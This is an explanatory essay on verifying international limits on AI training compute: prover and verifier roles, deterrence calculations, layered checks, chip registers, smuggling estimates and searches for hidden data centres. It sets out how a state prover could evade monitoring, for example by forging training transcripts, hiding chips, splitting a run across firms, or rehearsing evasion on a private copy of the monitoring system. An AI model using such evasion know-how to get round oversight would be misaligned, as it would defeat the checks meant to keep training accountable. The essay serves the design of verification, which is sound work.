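# Provers and verifiers in AI compute monitoring, and when a prover can escape detection

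## The prover, the verifier and the records between them

Compute monitoring checks whether a company or state has kept agreed rules on artificial intelligence (AI), by examining what its computer chips have done. The prover owns or runs the chips and must show that it kept the rules. The verifier demands evidence from the prover and tests it. Monitoring is possible because training the most capable AI models occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Researchers have published several designs since 2023, though some of the hardware those designs depend on does not exist yet.

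*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that forbids training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring, and anything smaller is unrestricted. The limit is low. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about four times as much. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. But suppose two rival states did sign one, and a year later one of them declares that it has complied. The other wants proof because it does not trust its rival's word, but the rival will not hand over its models and data for inspection. Since both states are bound by the agreement, each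 is the prover for its own chips and the verifier for the other's.

### Training, inference and the unit of computation

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for the weights. The chips run a batch of data through the network, compute how each weight should change to reduce the error, update the weights, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Inference means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. The draft agreement restricts training and permits inference on existing models, so monitoring begins with finding out whether a set of chips is doing training or inference.

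A verifier who has found a data centre and knows that its chips are training still has most of the work to do. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a detailed design for monitoring the training of models such as the language model Chinchilla, points out that a beneficial training run and a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

That work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a fractional part. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ of them a second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, a thousand chips would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen chips would take about two years. This helps explain another rule in the draft, which bans concentrations of more than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

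A limit of this kind is a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Whoever writes the threshold has to specify which operations count. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) distinguishes the operations a chip executes from those the algorithm requires, and the two totals can differ. Chips can also calculate with integers, and those operations are not FLOP. On Nvidia's older A100, the peak rate doubles from 312 to 624 trillion operations a second when work moves from a 16-bit floating-point format to an 8-bit integer one. A United States executive order that for a time required developers to report their largest models covered both kinds by counting "integer or floating-point operations". Its threshold was 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the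 limit in the draft agreement.

### Where the two roles come from

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from theoretical computer science. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) treats a proof as a conversation between two machines. The prover has unlimited computing power and tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has limited time, but it can toss coins to help choose its questions. The procedure must have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement with probability close to one. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a tiny probability of convincing the verifier of a false statement. The verifier therefore needs to trust only its own coin tosses, and it does not need to know how the prover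 works.

In one example, the prover claims that a number y is not a "quadratic residue" modulo x, meaning that no square number leaves the same remainder as y when divided by x. The verifier secretly prepares a list of numbers, tossing a coin for each. On heads it writes down the remainder of a random square, and on tails the remainder of a random square multiplied by y. It then asks the prover which entries are quadratic residues. If the claim is true, only the heads entries are, and a prover with enough computing power can identify them all. If the claim is false, the two kinds of entry look exactly alike and the prover can only guess. With twenty numbers, the chance of guessing them all correctly is less than one in a million.

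In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow the terms "completeness" and "soundness" from this literature, as other designers of compute monitoring do. Completeness means that a state that kept to the limit passes the check and is not falsely accused. Soundness means that a state that exceeded the limit and denies doing so fails the check.

The comparison with the number puzzle has limits. In the puzzle, all of the uncertainty comes from the coin tosses, so the verifier can make the risk of error as small as it likes by using a longer list. In a data centre, much of the risk comes from other sources, such as a chip unknown to the verifier, an altered sensor or a forged record that passes the test. Repeating the test does little to reduce these risks, because the same forged record will pass again. A reported 90 per cent probability of detecting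 violations may therefore account only for the random chance in the test.

### Why it is harder to prove that something did not happen

Suppose the prover wants to show that it trained a certain model with 10²³ FLOP. It can produce a training transcript, which records the data order, settings and intermediate checkpoints that should reproduce the model. The verifier can then ask for re-execution, in which somebody runs part of the computation again to check whether it gives the reported result. One good record can provide much of the evidence needed to settle the claim.

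"We trained nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP" is a claim about every chip the prover has, at every hour of the year, so no single record can settle it. Shavit suggests that responsible companies could start disclosing hashed transcripts of their large training runs, but adds that this would not prove that they had trained no other models. The number puzzle also ended in the proof of a negative, but that proof depended only on two numbers that both parties could see.

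To get round this difficulty, the prover accounts for all of its large-scale computing and the verifier checks the account. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into three parts. The verifier must establish that the declared work, meaning the computations the prover reports, took place as reported and stayed within the rules, that the known chips did no undeclared work, and that the prover has no large stock of chips elsewhere. If all of this holds, no large forbidden run can have taken place. The declarations must therefore be correct and leave nothing out. Baker and colleagues limit the claim to computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. Even at that scale, small breaches in different parts of the account can add up to a large one, so they propose setting the threshold for each part below the overall threshold.

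### Commitments, challenges and the division of labour

Records are of little use to the verifier if the prover can write them after learning what the verifier will ask. The prover can rule this out by committing to each record in advance. It puts the record through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (the hash), and gives the verifier the hash immediately. When the prover later hands over the file, the verifier computes the hash again and compares the two. Any change to the file changes the hash, and there is no practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The hash therefore fixes the content of the record without revealing it. But the prover can also commit to a false record, so a matching hash shows only that the record has not changed since the commitment.

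The verifier then picks some of the committed records at random and challenges the prover to produce them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that this sample includes a false record. If a share p of the records is false, k random challenges include at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, however many records there are in total. With 3,200 challenges, that probability is 96 per cent if one record in a thousand is false, but only about 0.3 per cent if one in a million is. The formula also gives the chance of detection only if the test recognises every false record it checks.

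The published designs use different hardware but divide the labour in much the same way.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running the chips | Prover | It owns or operates them and decides what they compute. |
| Making the records | Prover, alongside a device that the verifier has grounds to trust | The prover saves the transcripts. A separate trace comes from software built into the chip (Shavit) or from network taps, devices on the data cables that copy or fingerprint all traffic (Cankaya and colleagues). |
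| Storing the records | Prover keeps the full records, verifier keeps the hashes | The records contain trade secrets and customers' data. |
| Choosing the samples | Verifier, at random, once it has the hashes | A prover that knew the choice in advance could be honest only where it mattered. |
| Testing the samples | Both parties, on isolated computers that both accept | The verifier needs a genuine test and the prover needs secrecy. |
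| Drawing the conclusion | Verifier | It is the party that has to be convinced. |

The prover carries most of the burden, including storing the records for as long as the agreement requires. It cannot escape detection by losing them or refusing to cooperate. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to take part is itself a sign of guilt.

### The covert adversary

How good the tests must be depends on what kind of adversary the verifier expects. Cryptographers traditionally considered two kinds. A semi-honest adversary follows the procedure but tries to learn more from the messages than it should, and a malicious one may do anything at all. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where being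 caught damages a reputation. In compute monitoring, the covert adversary is a prover that will break the rules only if it expects to keep looking compliant. Shavit makes this assumption, and so does *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which applies it to rival states.

Aumann and Lindell quantify this idea with a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a way of cheating could succeed with probability p, the honest parties must catch the cheat with a probability of at least ε × p. Cheating can still succeed, but the weaker guarantee allows a much more efficient procedure. In their general protocol for two parties, one side prepares several encrypted copies of a computation and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies are enough for a deterrence factor of one half, and ten raise it to about nine tenths.

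When a party breaks the rules openly, as a state would by expelling inspectors and announcing a forbidden training run, the verifier has nothing left to detect, and the response is a matter of sanctions or other pressure. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* explains that a covert adversary is easier to handle because it loses if it is discovered even once, whereas an open attacker can try any method as often as it likes. Imperfect checks can therefore be good enough, provided that the likely consequences of discovery outweigh the gain from cheating.

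That proviso may not hold. In the strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheat who is caught gains nothing, and they remark that bank robbers would be less deterred if they could keep the money. A state that completes a forbidden training run before the verifier finds out still has the weights, and Shavit notes that copies of weights can spread without detection. The party that detects cheating must also be able to prove it to others. In the basic covert model, it cannot persuade an outsider, such as a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model with a certificate that the honest party can publish and that nobody can forge to frame the innocent. A state that hopes its allies will join it in sanctions needs similar evidence.

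### Companies, states and hostile verifiers

Shavit considers two settings, domestic and international oversight. In domestic oversight, the prover is a company and the verifier is a regulator in the country where it operates. The regulator can require the company to keep records, as governments already do for financial transactions, and can impose civil or criminal penalties. In international oversight, the verifier is another government or an international body, and the prover submits to inspection because it benefits from the other side's restraint. This is why Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear arms control offers models for both kinds of international verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks as a third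 party.

A scheme that satisfies a regulator may still fail between states, because a state has more ways to cheat than a company. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies act together and have the best hacking capabilities in the world. Such a prover could spread one training run across many companies' chips, and a verifier that samples one company at a time would be unlikely to notice. If the chips' manufacturer is also cooperating, the verifier cannot rely on the chips' own records alone.

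The verifier may be just as hostile. In Cankaya's worst case, it too is a government colluding with its companies, and it wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Copying the weights would give it the model without the expense of training it.

In the number puzzle, a dishonest verifier can put 42 at the head of the list instead of a number made by the rules. It then learns from the prover's honest answer whether 42 is a quadratic residue, which it has no known quick way to work out itself. Goldwasser and colleagues allowed for this by defining a zero-knowledge proof as one from which even a dishonest verifier learns essentially nothing except that the statement is true. Compute monitoring is open to a similar trick, since a verifier that chooses which records to examine might choose the ones it would most like to read. This is one reason to test the records inside an evaluation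 facility, an isolated set of computers that releases only an agreed result. Cankaya and colleagues also split the optical cable that carries the hashes to the verifier, so that the prover receives an identical copy and can check that the cable carries nothing else.

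## What has to fail for a violation to go undetected

### What counts as defeat

A prover defeats a monitoring scheme when it completes a violation that matters and the verifier never gets evidence it can act on, or gets it too late. Older arms control agreements contain similar qualifications. The International Atomic Energy Agency's agreements with states aim at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Total certainty is unobtainable, as the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 study of verification notes, so governments have to decide what scale of evasion would be militarily significant.

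Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, applied this standard in December 1987 to a treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. In a speech reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. But it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, so he did not consider them a significant capability.

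That reassurance does not apply well to AI. A secretly trained model needs no bases or troops, and Shavit expects that its owner could run it on consumer hardware, although serving it to millions of users would still take many chips. The verifier therefore has to catch the training itself. But if the legal limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, Shavit's scheme guarantees a high probability of detection only for runs that reach 2 × 10²⁴. Only a record made after a run passes the limit can prove a violation, and a run that stops just above the limit leaves little time to make one. The verifier can compensate by setting its detection threshold at half the legal limit. Shavit also argues that a smaller excess may have limited consequences, since each addition of compute improves a model less than the last. Cankaya leaves open what scale of covert computing would matter, and whether one secret training run would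 defeat a treaty meant to slow AI down.

The evidence also has to reach the verifier in a form it can use. Aumann and Lindell point out that a cheating party's messages may differ from an honest party's even when the honest parties have no practical way to tell them apart. Similarly, an incriminating record on a chip doesn't help the verifier if nobody inspects the chip.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a "critical time", the longest delay in detection that still lets an agreement meet its objectives. For a ban on training, detection may have to come before the run ends, because the owner of a finished model can copy it freely. Shavit's worked examples allow the verifier thirty days after the end of a run. To intervene sooner, the verifier can look for runs that have reached only a fraction of the limit, and inspect chips on a rolling basis. Rules like those that Scher and colleagues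 propose for a possible future treaty would make this easier. Training above 10²² FLOP would need approval, so a secret run would break the rules long before it reached 10²⁴. But Baker and colleagues estimate that most verification methods cost about ten times as much if they have to work ten times as fast.

### The chain of guarantees

Shavit's design depends on five guarantees, ranging from the verifier's knowledge of the chips to its reading of the training transcripts. Any of them can fail, and each failure gives the prover a way to escape detection. In this design, each chip records weight snapshots, which are copies or hashes of the part of a neural network that the chip holds in memory at a random moment.

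Baker and colleagues reach a similar list by splitting the verifier's job into four subgoals. For declared work, 1.A covers accuracy and 1.B covers compliance with the rules. For undeclared work, 2.A covers known data centres and 2.B covers hidden ones. The table compares the two schemes and adds two conditions about the use of evidence.

| What the verifier relies on | Condition for defeat | Subgoal |
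|---|---|---|
| It knows of all the chips that could take part in a large run. | The prover has enough chips that the verifier does not know about. | 2.B |
| Those chips leave records of their work. | Known chips did the forbidden work and left no usable record. | 2.A |
| If the prover hides the records, inspectors find at least one of the chips involved. | The inspectors missed every such chip, or did not recognise tampering. | 2.A |
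| Its tests catch a false transcript. | A false transcript passed. | 1.A |
| A true transcript reveals the violation. | The transcript was true and the verifier overlooked the violation in it. | 1.B |
| It can show that the evidence points to cheating. | The prover explained the evidence away. | None |
| The evidence arrives in time for a response. | The violation had already paid off. | None |

Shavit acknowledges a gap in the guarantee about records. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knows of no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether it is training a neural network. Until someone finds one, some chips will have to be exempt from keeping snapshots, and the guarantee will cover only the chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor.

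A failure under subgoal 1.B involves no false statement. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a prover honestly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences and hopes that nobody notices.

The last two conditions fall outside the subgoals. Baker and colleagues discuss ambiguous findings separately and treat speed as a quality every method should have. Ambiguity is a serious problem for deterrence because a mismatch in the records can come from cheating, a faulty test or a stray cosmic ray. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* argues that exactly reproducible results would at least prevent a prover from blaming a mismatch on numerical noise.

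The prover needs only one of the seven conditions to hold, and it will presumably choose the easiest. Baker and colleagues conclude that a scheme's overall chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest subgoal. Suppose the verifier would detect 90 per cent of violations under three of the subgoals but only 40 per cent of those that use hidden data centres. The scheme's overall chance of detection is then about 40 per cent, and better tests of transcripts will not raise it. The rule is approximate because the easiest violation to hide may also be too expensive to carry out.

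For a violation to go undetected, the failure has to cover the whole training run. Thousands of chips may take part in the run, and in Shavit's design a single chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to prove the violation, provided that the verifier finds the snapshot and the later steps of verification work.

### How likely detection has to be

A covert adversary weighs the risk of detection against the gain, so the verifier needs to know how high the risk must be to deter a violation. Let G be the prover's gain from the violation, L its loss from penalties such as sanctions after detection, and p the probability of detection. The payoff from compliance is set to zero.

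Suppose a prover gains G by cheating, is detected with probability p, and incurs a penalty L if detected. If it keeps the gain even when detected, its average return from cheating is G − pL, which is negative when p is greater than G/L. If it loses the gain when detected, the average return is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) contains both conditions in different notation. Its example of a violator who keeps the gain even when caught is a passenger without a ticket on public transport in Munich. The passenger saves the fare whether or not an inspector comes, so to deter them, the chance of an inspection has to exceed the fare divided by the fine, which is 5 per cent for a fare of €3 and a fine of €60. In the paper's arms control model, a state that is caught gets the penalty and no gain, so the lower requirement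 applies.

The difference becomes important when the gain is large. In this example the penalty is always 100 units.

| Gain (G) | Detection must exceed, if the cheater keeps the gain | Detection must exceed, if the cheater loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 150 | No probability is enough | 60% |
| 400 | No probability is enough | 80% |

If the cheater keeps a gain of 150, even certain detection leaves it 50 units better off after the penalty. Better monitoring cannot deter it, so the parties would have to raise the penalty or take back the gain. If the cheater loses the gain when caught, some probability of detection below 100 per cent is always enough to deter cheating, although the required probability approaches 100 per cent as the gain grows.

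A prover caught halfway through a training run may keep a share k of the gain it sought. To deter it, the detection probability p must exceed G/((1 − k)G + L), where G is the full gain and L is the penalty. With a gain of 150 and a penalty of 100, deterring a prover that would keep half the gain takes a detection probability above about 86 per cent. If it would keep two thirds or more, no probability deters it. Early detection can therefore make deterrence possible where late detection, however certain, would not. For extreme cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could demand that the prover switch off its computing clusters during an investigation, which would stop the gain from growing.

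False alarms also raise the detection probability needed to deter a violation, because they make compliance less attractive. Suppose that detection removes the gain G from a violation and brings a penalty L, and that an honest prover faces a false alarm with probability α and loses F when one occurs. In Avenhaus's model, the detection probability p must then exceed (G + αF)/(G + L). With a gain of 60, a penalty of 100, and a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm that causes a loss of 50, the required probability rises from 37.5 to about 44 per cent.

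False alarms also give the verifier a reason to stop inspecting. If the other state always complied, the verifier would prefer to stop and spare both sides the false alarms, and the other state could then cheat safely. Avenhaus shows that the verifier can avoid this problem by always inspecting and credibly announcing in advance what rate of false alarms it will accept.

These calculations all depend on G and L, which the verifier can only estimate. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model may judge G to be far larger than any penalty the other parties are willing to impose. Aumann and Lindell also allow for adversaries that accept a small risk of exposure, and note that a definition that ignores such adversaries gives no protection against them. Cankaya's remark that a covert adversary loses if it is discovered even once therefore holds only if the loss is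 large enough.

### Independent layers and common weaknesses

A verifier can raise p by using several methods at once. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete layer would cover all four subgoals by itself. The prover can still choose which subgoal to attack, but it has to get past every layer that covers that subgoal. Baker and colleagues expect a determined prover could probably get round the hardware layers for now, and say these layers need substantial further research.

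Suppose that three checks each miss 30 per cent of violations. If their failures are independent, a violation gets past all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If all three fail for the same reason, whatever gets past one gets past the others, and the probability is 30 per cent. In the earlier example, where the gain was 400 and the penalty 100, the chance of detection had to exceed 80 per cent to deter the prover, even if a prover who was caught also lost the gain. Three independent checks would deter that prover because they detect 97.3 per cent of violations, but three checks with the same weakness would detect only 70 per cent, which is too few.

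Most real cases probably lie in between. If one common weakness defeats all three checks in 10 per cent of cases, their other failures are independent, and each check misses 30 per cent of cases overall, then the three together miss about 11 per cent. That is about four times as many as three independent checks would miss. A fourth check of the same kind would reduce the figure only to about 10.2 per cent, and adding more checks of that kind could never bring it below 10 per cent.

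The published designs have weaknesses that could affect several detection methods at once. Network taps, power meters and chip logs reveal nothing about a data centre where none of them is installed. Taps and sensors may also send their data to the same evaluation facility, where a fault would affect both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both become less effective if the prover confines its secret to a few loyal people.

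One check may also depend directly on another. Kimpson and colleagues study whether a verifier can use power consumption to find undeclared work. Their analysis assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work ran, and they note that a power meter alone cannot confirm the second assumption. If a false declaration has already passed the other tests, the power check starts from the wrong figure, so the verifier should not multiply the two miss rates as if they were independent.

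*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) found that repeating a check can add little to detection. The check re-runs a step of an AI workflow and compares the new answers with the recorded one. In one experiment, a dishonest party recorded a confident but wrong answer to the question actually asked. One re-run caught 3 of 29 fabrications and five re-runs caught 2 of 29, a difference small enough to be chance. If each re-run had been an independent opportunity for detection, five would have caught about 40 per cent. The paper attributes this to the choice of threshold, which sets how different an answer must be before the check rejects it. The sample was small, but the experiment also shows that a reported detection rate depends heavily on the kind of cheating tested. Earlier versions used only another kind of fabrication, and their results would have supported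 a claim of 100 per cent detection.

### Rehearsal on a private copy

Cankaya argues for layered monitoring because a covert adversary has to succeed every time. The argument is strong if each attempt carries a separate risk of detection. If the chance of detection were an independent 1 per cent each day, a hundred-day training run would have about a 63 per cent chance of being detected.

Cankaya himself raises the main objection. A state can build a private copy of the monitoring system, test evasion methods on it in secret, and use only those that prove reliable. Failures on the copy have no consequences. If a sensor does not register some kind of activity, the risk of detection no longer accumulates from day to day. Two of the simulated cheats in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* have a similar advantage, because they know the rule and can run the step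 under test as freely as the verifier can.

He answers that rehearsal still leaves the prover with a hard task, because it must get past all the layers at the same time, on every attempt, using a flaw that open testing has not already exposed. The more weaknesses the layers share, the less reassuring this is, because a prover with a good copy and plenty of time can look for flaws that disable several layers together.

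But some parts of a scheme are much harder to copy. The prover can rehearse a random inspection, but the rehearsal won't reveal which chips the verifier will choose. Nor can it practise against tests it has never seen. Aumann and Lindell warn that cheats may be able to bypass a test once it is a known part of the procedure. Shavit suggests that verifiers build up secret collections of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods secret. Even an imperfect secret test may deter cheating, because the prover has to commit to its transcript before it learns how the verifier will examine it. The prover has reason to resist secret tests, since they could extract more than the agreed result from its confidential data. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could accept a secret test if the only output is a pass or a fail.

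People are also difficult to simulate. A prover can learn little from a copy of the equipment about whether an engineer will talk, and building and using the copy brings more engineers into the secret. Baker and colleagues expect the value of whistleblower programmes to depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, so a long rehearsal may increase the risk of a leak while reducing the risk of technical detection.

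Munich's ticket inspections are a small example of cheats studying the inspectors. In Avenhaus's model, fines should exactly cover the cost of inspections, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus explains this partly by the fact that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. Those passengers were less likely to be caught than the number of inspections suggested. Similarly, the p in the deterrence condition has to be the probability of detecting a prover that has studied the system. To estimate it, the verifier would need trials in which the people trying to cheat have had their own copy of the system to practise on.

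## Accounting for the chips, and the computing power left outside

An inspector can test only the chips that the verifier knows about. The first practical step is therefore to build a register of every AI chip, with its owner, operator and location. The register can miss some chips and still work, as long as those chips can't finish the violation while the result is still useful. The verifier has to work out how many missing chips would be too many.

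### From the factory to the data centre

The count begins at the factories because there are so few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the verifier follows each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre, and any factory whose chips it cannot follow has to stop production. They think this would work today because nobody could build a factory for leading AI chips in secret.

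A chipmaker can count its chips correctly and still misidentify their buyers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A production count would include those chips but attribute them to the front companies.

After chips leave the factory, a chain of custody provides a continuous record of who held each one and when. Each chip has a serial number, and its holders report every sale, move, breakdown and loss. The verifier can then check that the number of chips made so far equals the total installed, in transit, in storage and destroyed. Loss reports weaken this check because a holder could report a hidden chip as lost. A cautious verifier would count a chip reported lost as hidden until somebody produced it or its remains.

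The chip trade is far from this today. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise and two colleagues, recommends that a single body know where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. The register also needs to name each chip's user, because most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI.

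According to press figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 onwards, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. This accounting leaves about 50,000 chips unexplained but doesn't show where they went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

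Spot checks test whether the entries match the hardware. They work only if the prover cannot prepare the site and if the serial number belongs to the chip itself. Neither condition held in a case Gregory Allen described to a House of Representatives committee, in which smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied serial numbers onto other machines.

### From a training limit to a number of hidden chips

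Let C be the number of operations that the violation requires. If N hidden chips each have a peak speed of r operations a second, and the prover achieves a fraction u of that speed in practice, the run takes C/(N × r × u) seconds. To finish within a useful time T, the prover needs at least C/(r × u × T) hidden chips. The verifier has to keep the number of hidden chips below that.

The table uses H100s with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumes that the prover achieves 40 per cent of it, because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. The limits cover the range that Koopmanschap and Barten found in proposals for international agreements. One proposal sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The last column compares the three-month figure with the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than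 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100.

| Training limit (FLOP) | Hidden H100s needed to finish in a year | Hidden H100s needed to finish in three months | Three-month figure as a share of 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 320 | 0.002% |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 3,200 | 0.02% |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 32,000 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 320,000 | 2% |

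Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ against a prover that wants its model within three months requires a register that misses no more than about one chip in 47,000. For a limit of 10²⁷, the register could miss about one in fifty. A prover willing to train for a year needs only a quarter as many chips. Newer hardware also reduces the number needed, because one of Nvidia's B200 chips counts as more than two H100s.

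How long a prover would wait for its model depends on what it wants. A state trying to overtake a rival may need the model within months, but one that wants a particular dangerous capability may be willing to wait years. The verifier should therefore assume the longest wait the prover might accept.

### How many chips are already missing

Nobody has come close to accounting for the existing stock to within one chip in 47,000. Koopmanschap and Barten use another Epoch AI count, of 20.2 million physical chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

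The best evidence on deliberate concealment comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is equivalent to about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

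Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled computing power in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling, it got a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000. Its final estimate blends the two results.

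The estimate is careful, but its most important input, the share of smuggling that investigators detect, is an assumption. Epoch AI puts that share between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same known cases would imply a total eight times as large at 10 per cent as at 80 per cent. Megaspeed and a scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro account for nearly nine tenths of the recorded total, and no court has yet ruled on most of the allegations.

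Other evidence also suggests that the trade is large, but doesn't establish its size. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, looked for individual shipments and identified fifty, worth about $13.4 million in total, but considers this almost certainly an undercount. That total is less than half a per cent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures, which suggests that little of the trade appears in documents that name the chips.

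On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he had never acknowledged this before. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them, and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He did not say how many chips had been diverted. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire thought this number was the most important thing for Congress to find out, and that Huang either could not or would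 not supply it.

If China joined an agreement, it could declare the chips that had been smuggled in against American rules, and the verifier would inspect them like any others. It could also leave them out of its first declaration, and the smuggling estimates show how large that omission could be. Working together at 40 per cent of peak speed, 660,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour and 10²⁷ in about six weeks. But the chips probably belong to many buyers in many places, and the government would have to bring them under its control before it could use them for one run. The 90 per cent interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so the verifier could not use such an estimate to tell a complete declaration from one that was 100,000 chips short.

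### Searching for undeclared data centres

If the paperwork is inconclusive, the verifier can look for the data centres themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about ten megawatts. A site that size generally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. They cite a satellite image classifier that recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

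A site a tenth of that size can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container and use about as much electricity as an ordinary business, of which there are millions. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to conceal them, but cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 if somebody is. They add that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

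Together with the table, these results suggest that the search works much better for high limits than for low ones. A three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 320,000 hidden H100s and about 320 megawatts, which would be very hard to conceal at one site. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the prover needs 32,000 chips and might succeed in deliberately concealing them. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs only 320 chips and about a third of a megawatt, and a search from above is unlikely to find them. The verifier would then have to rely on the register, whistleblowers and intelligence.

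### Location checks and the law

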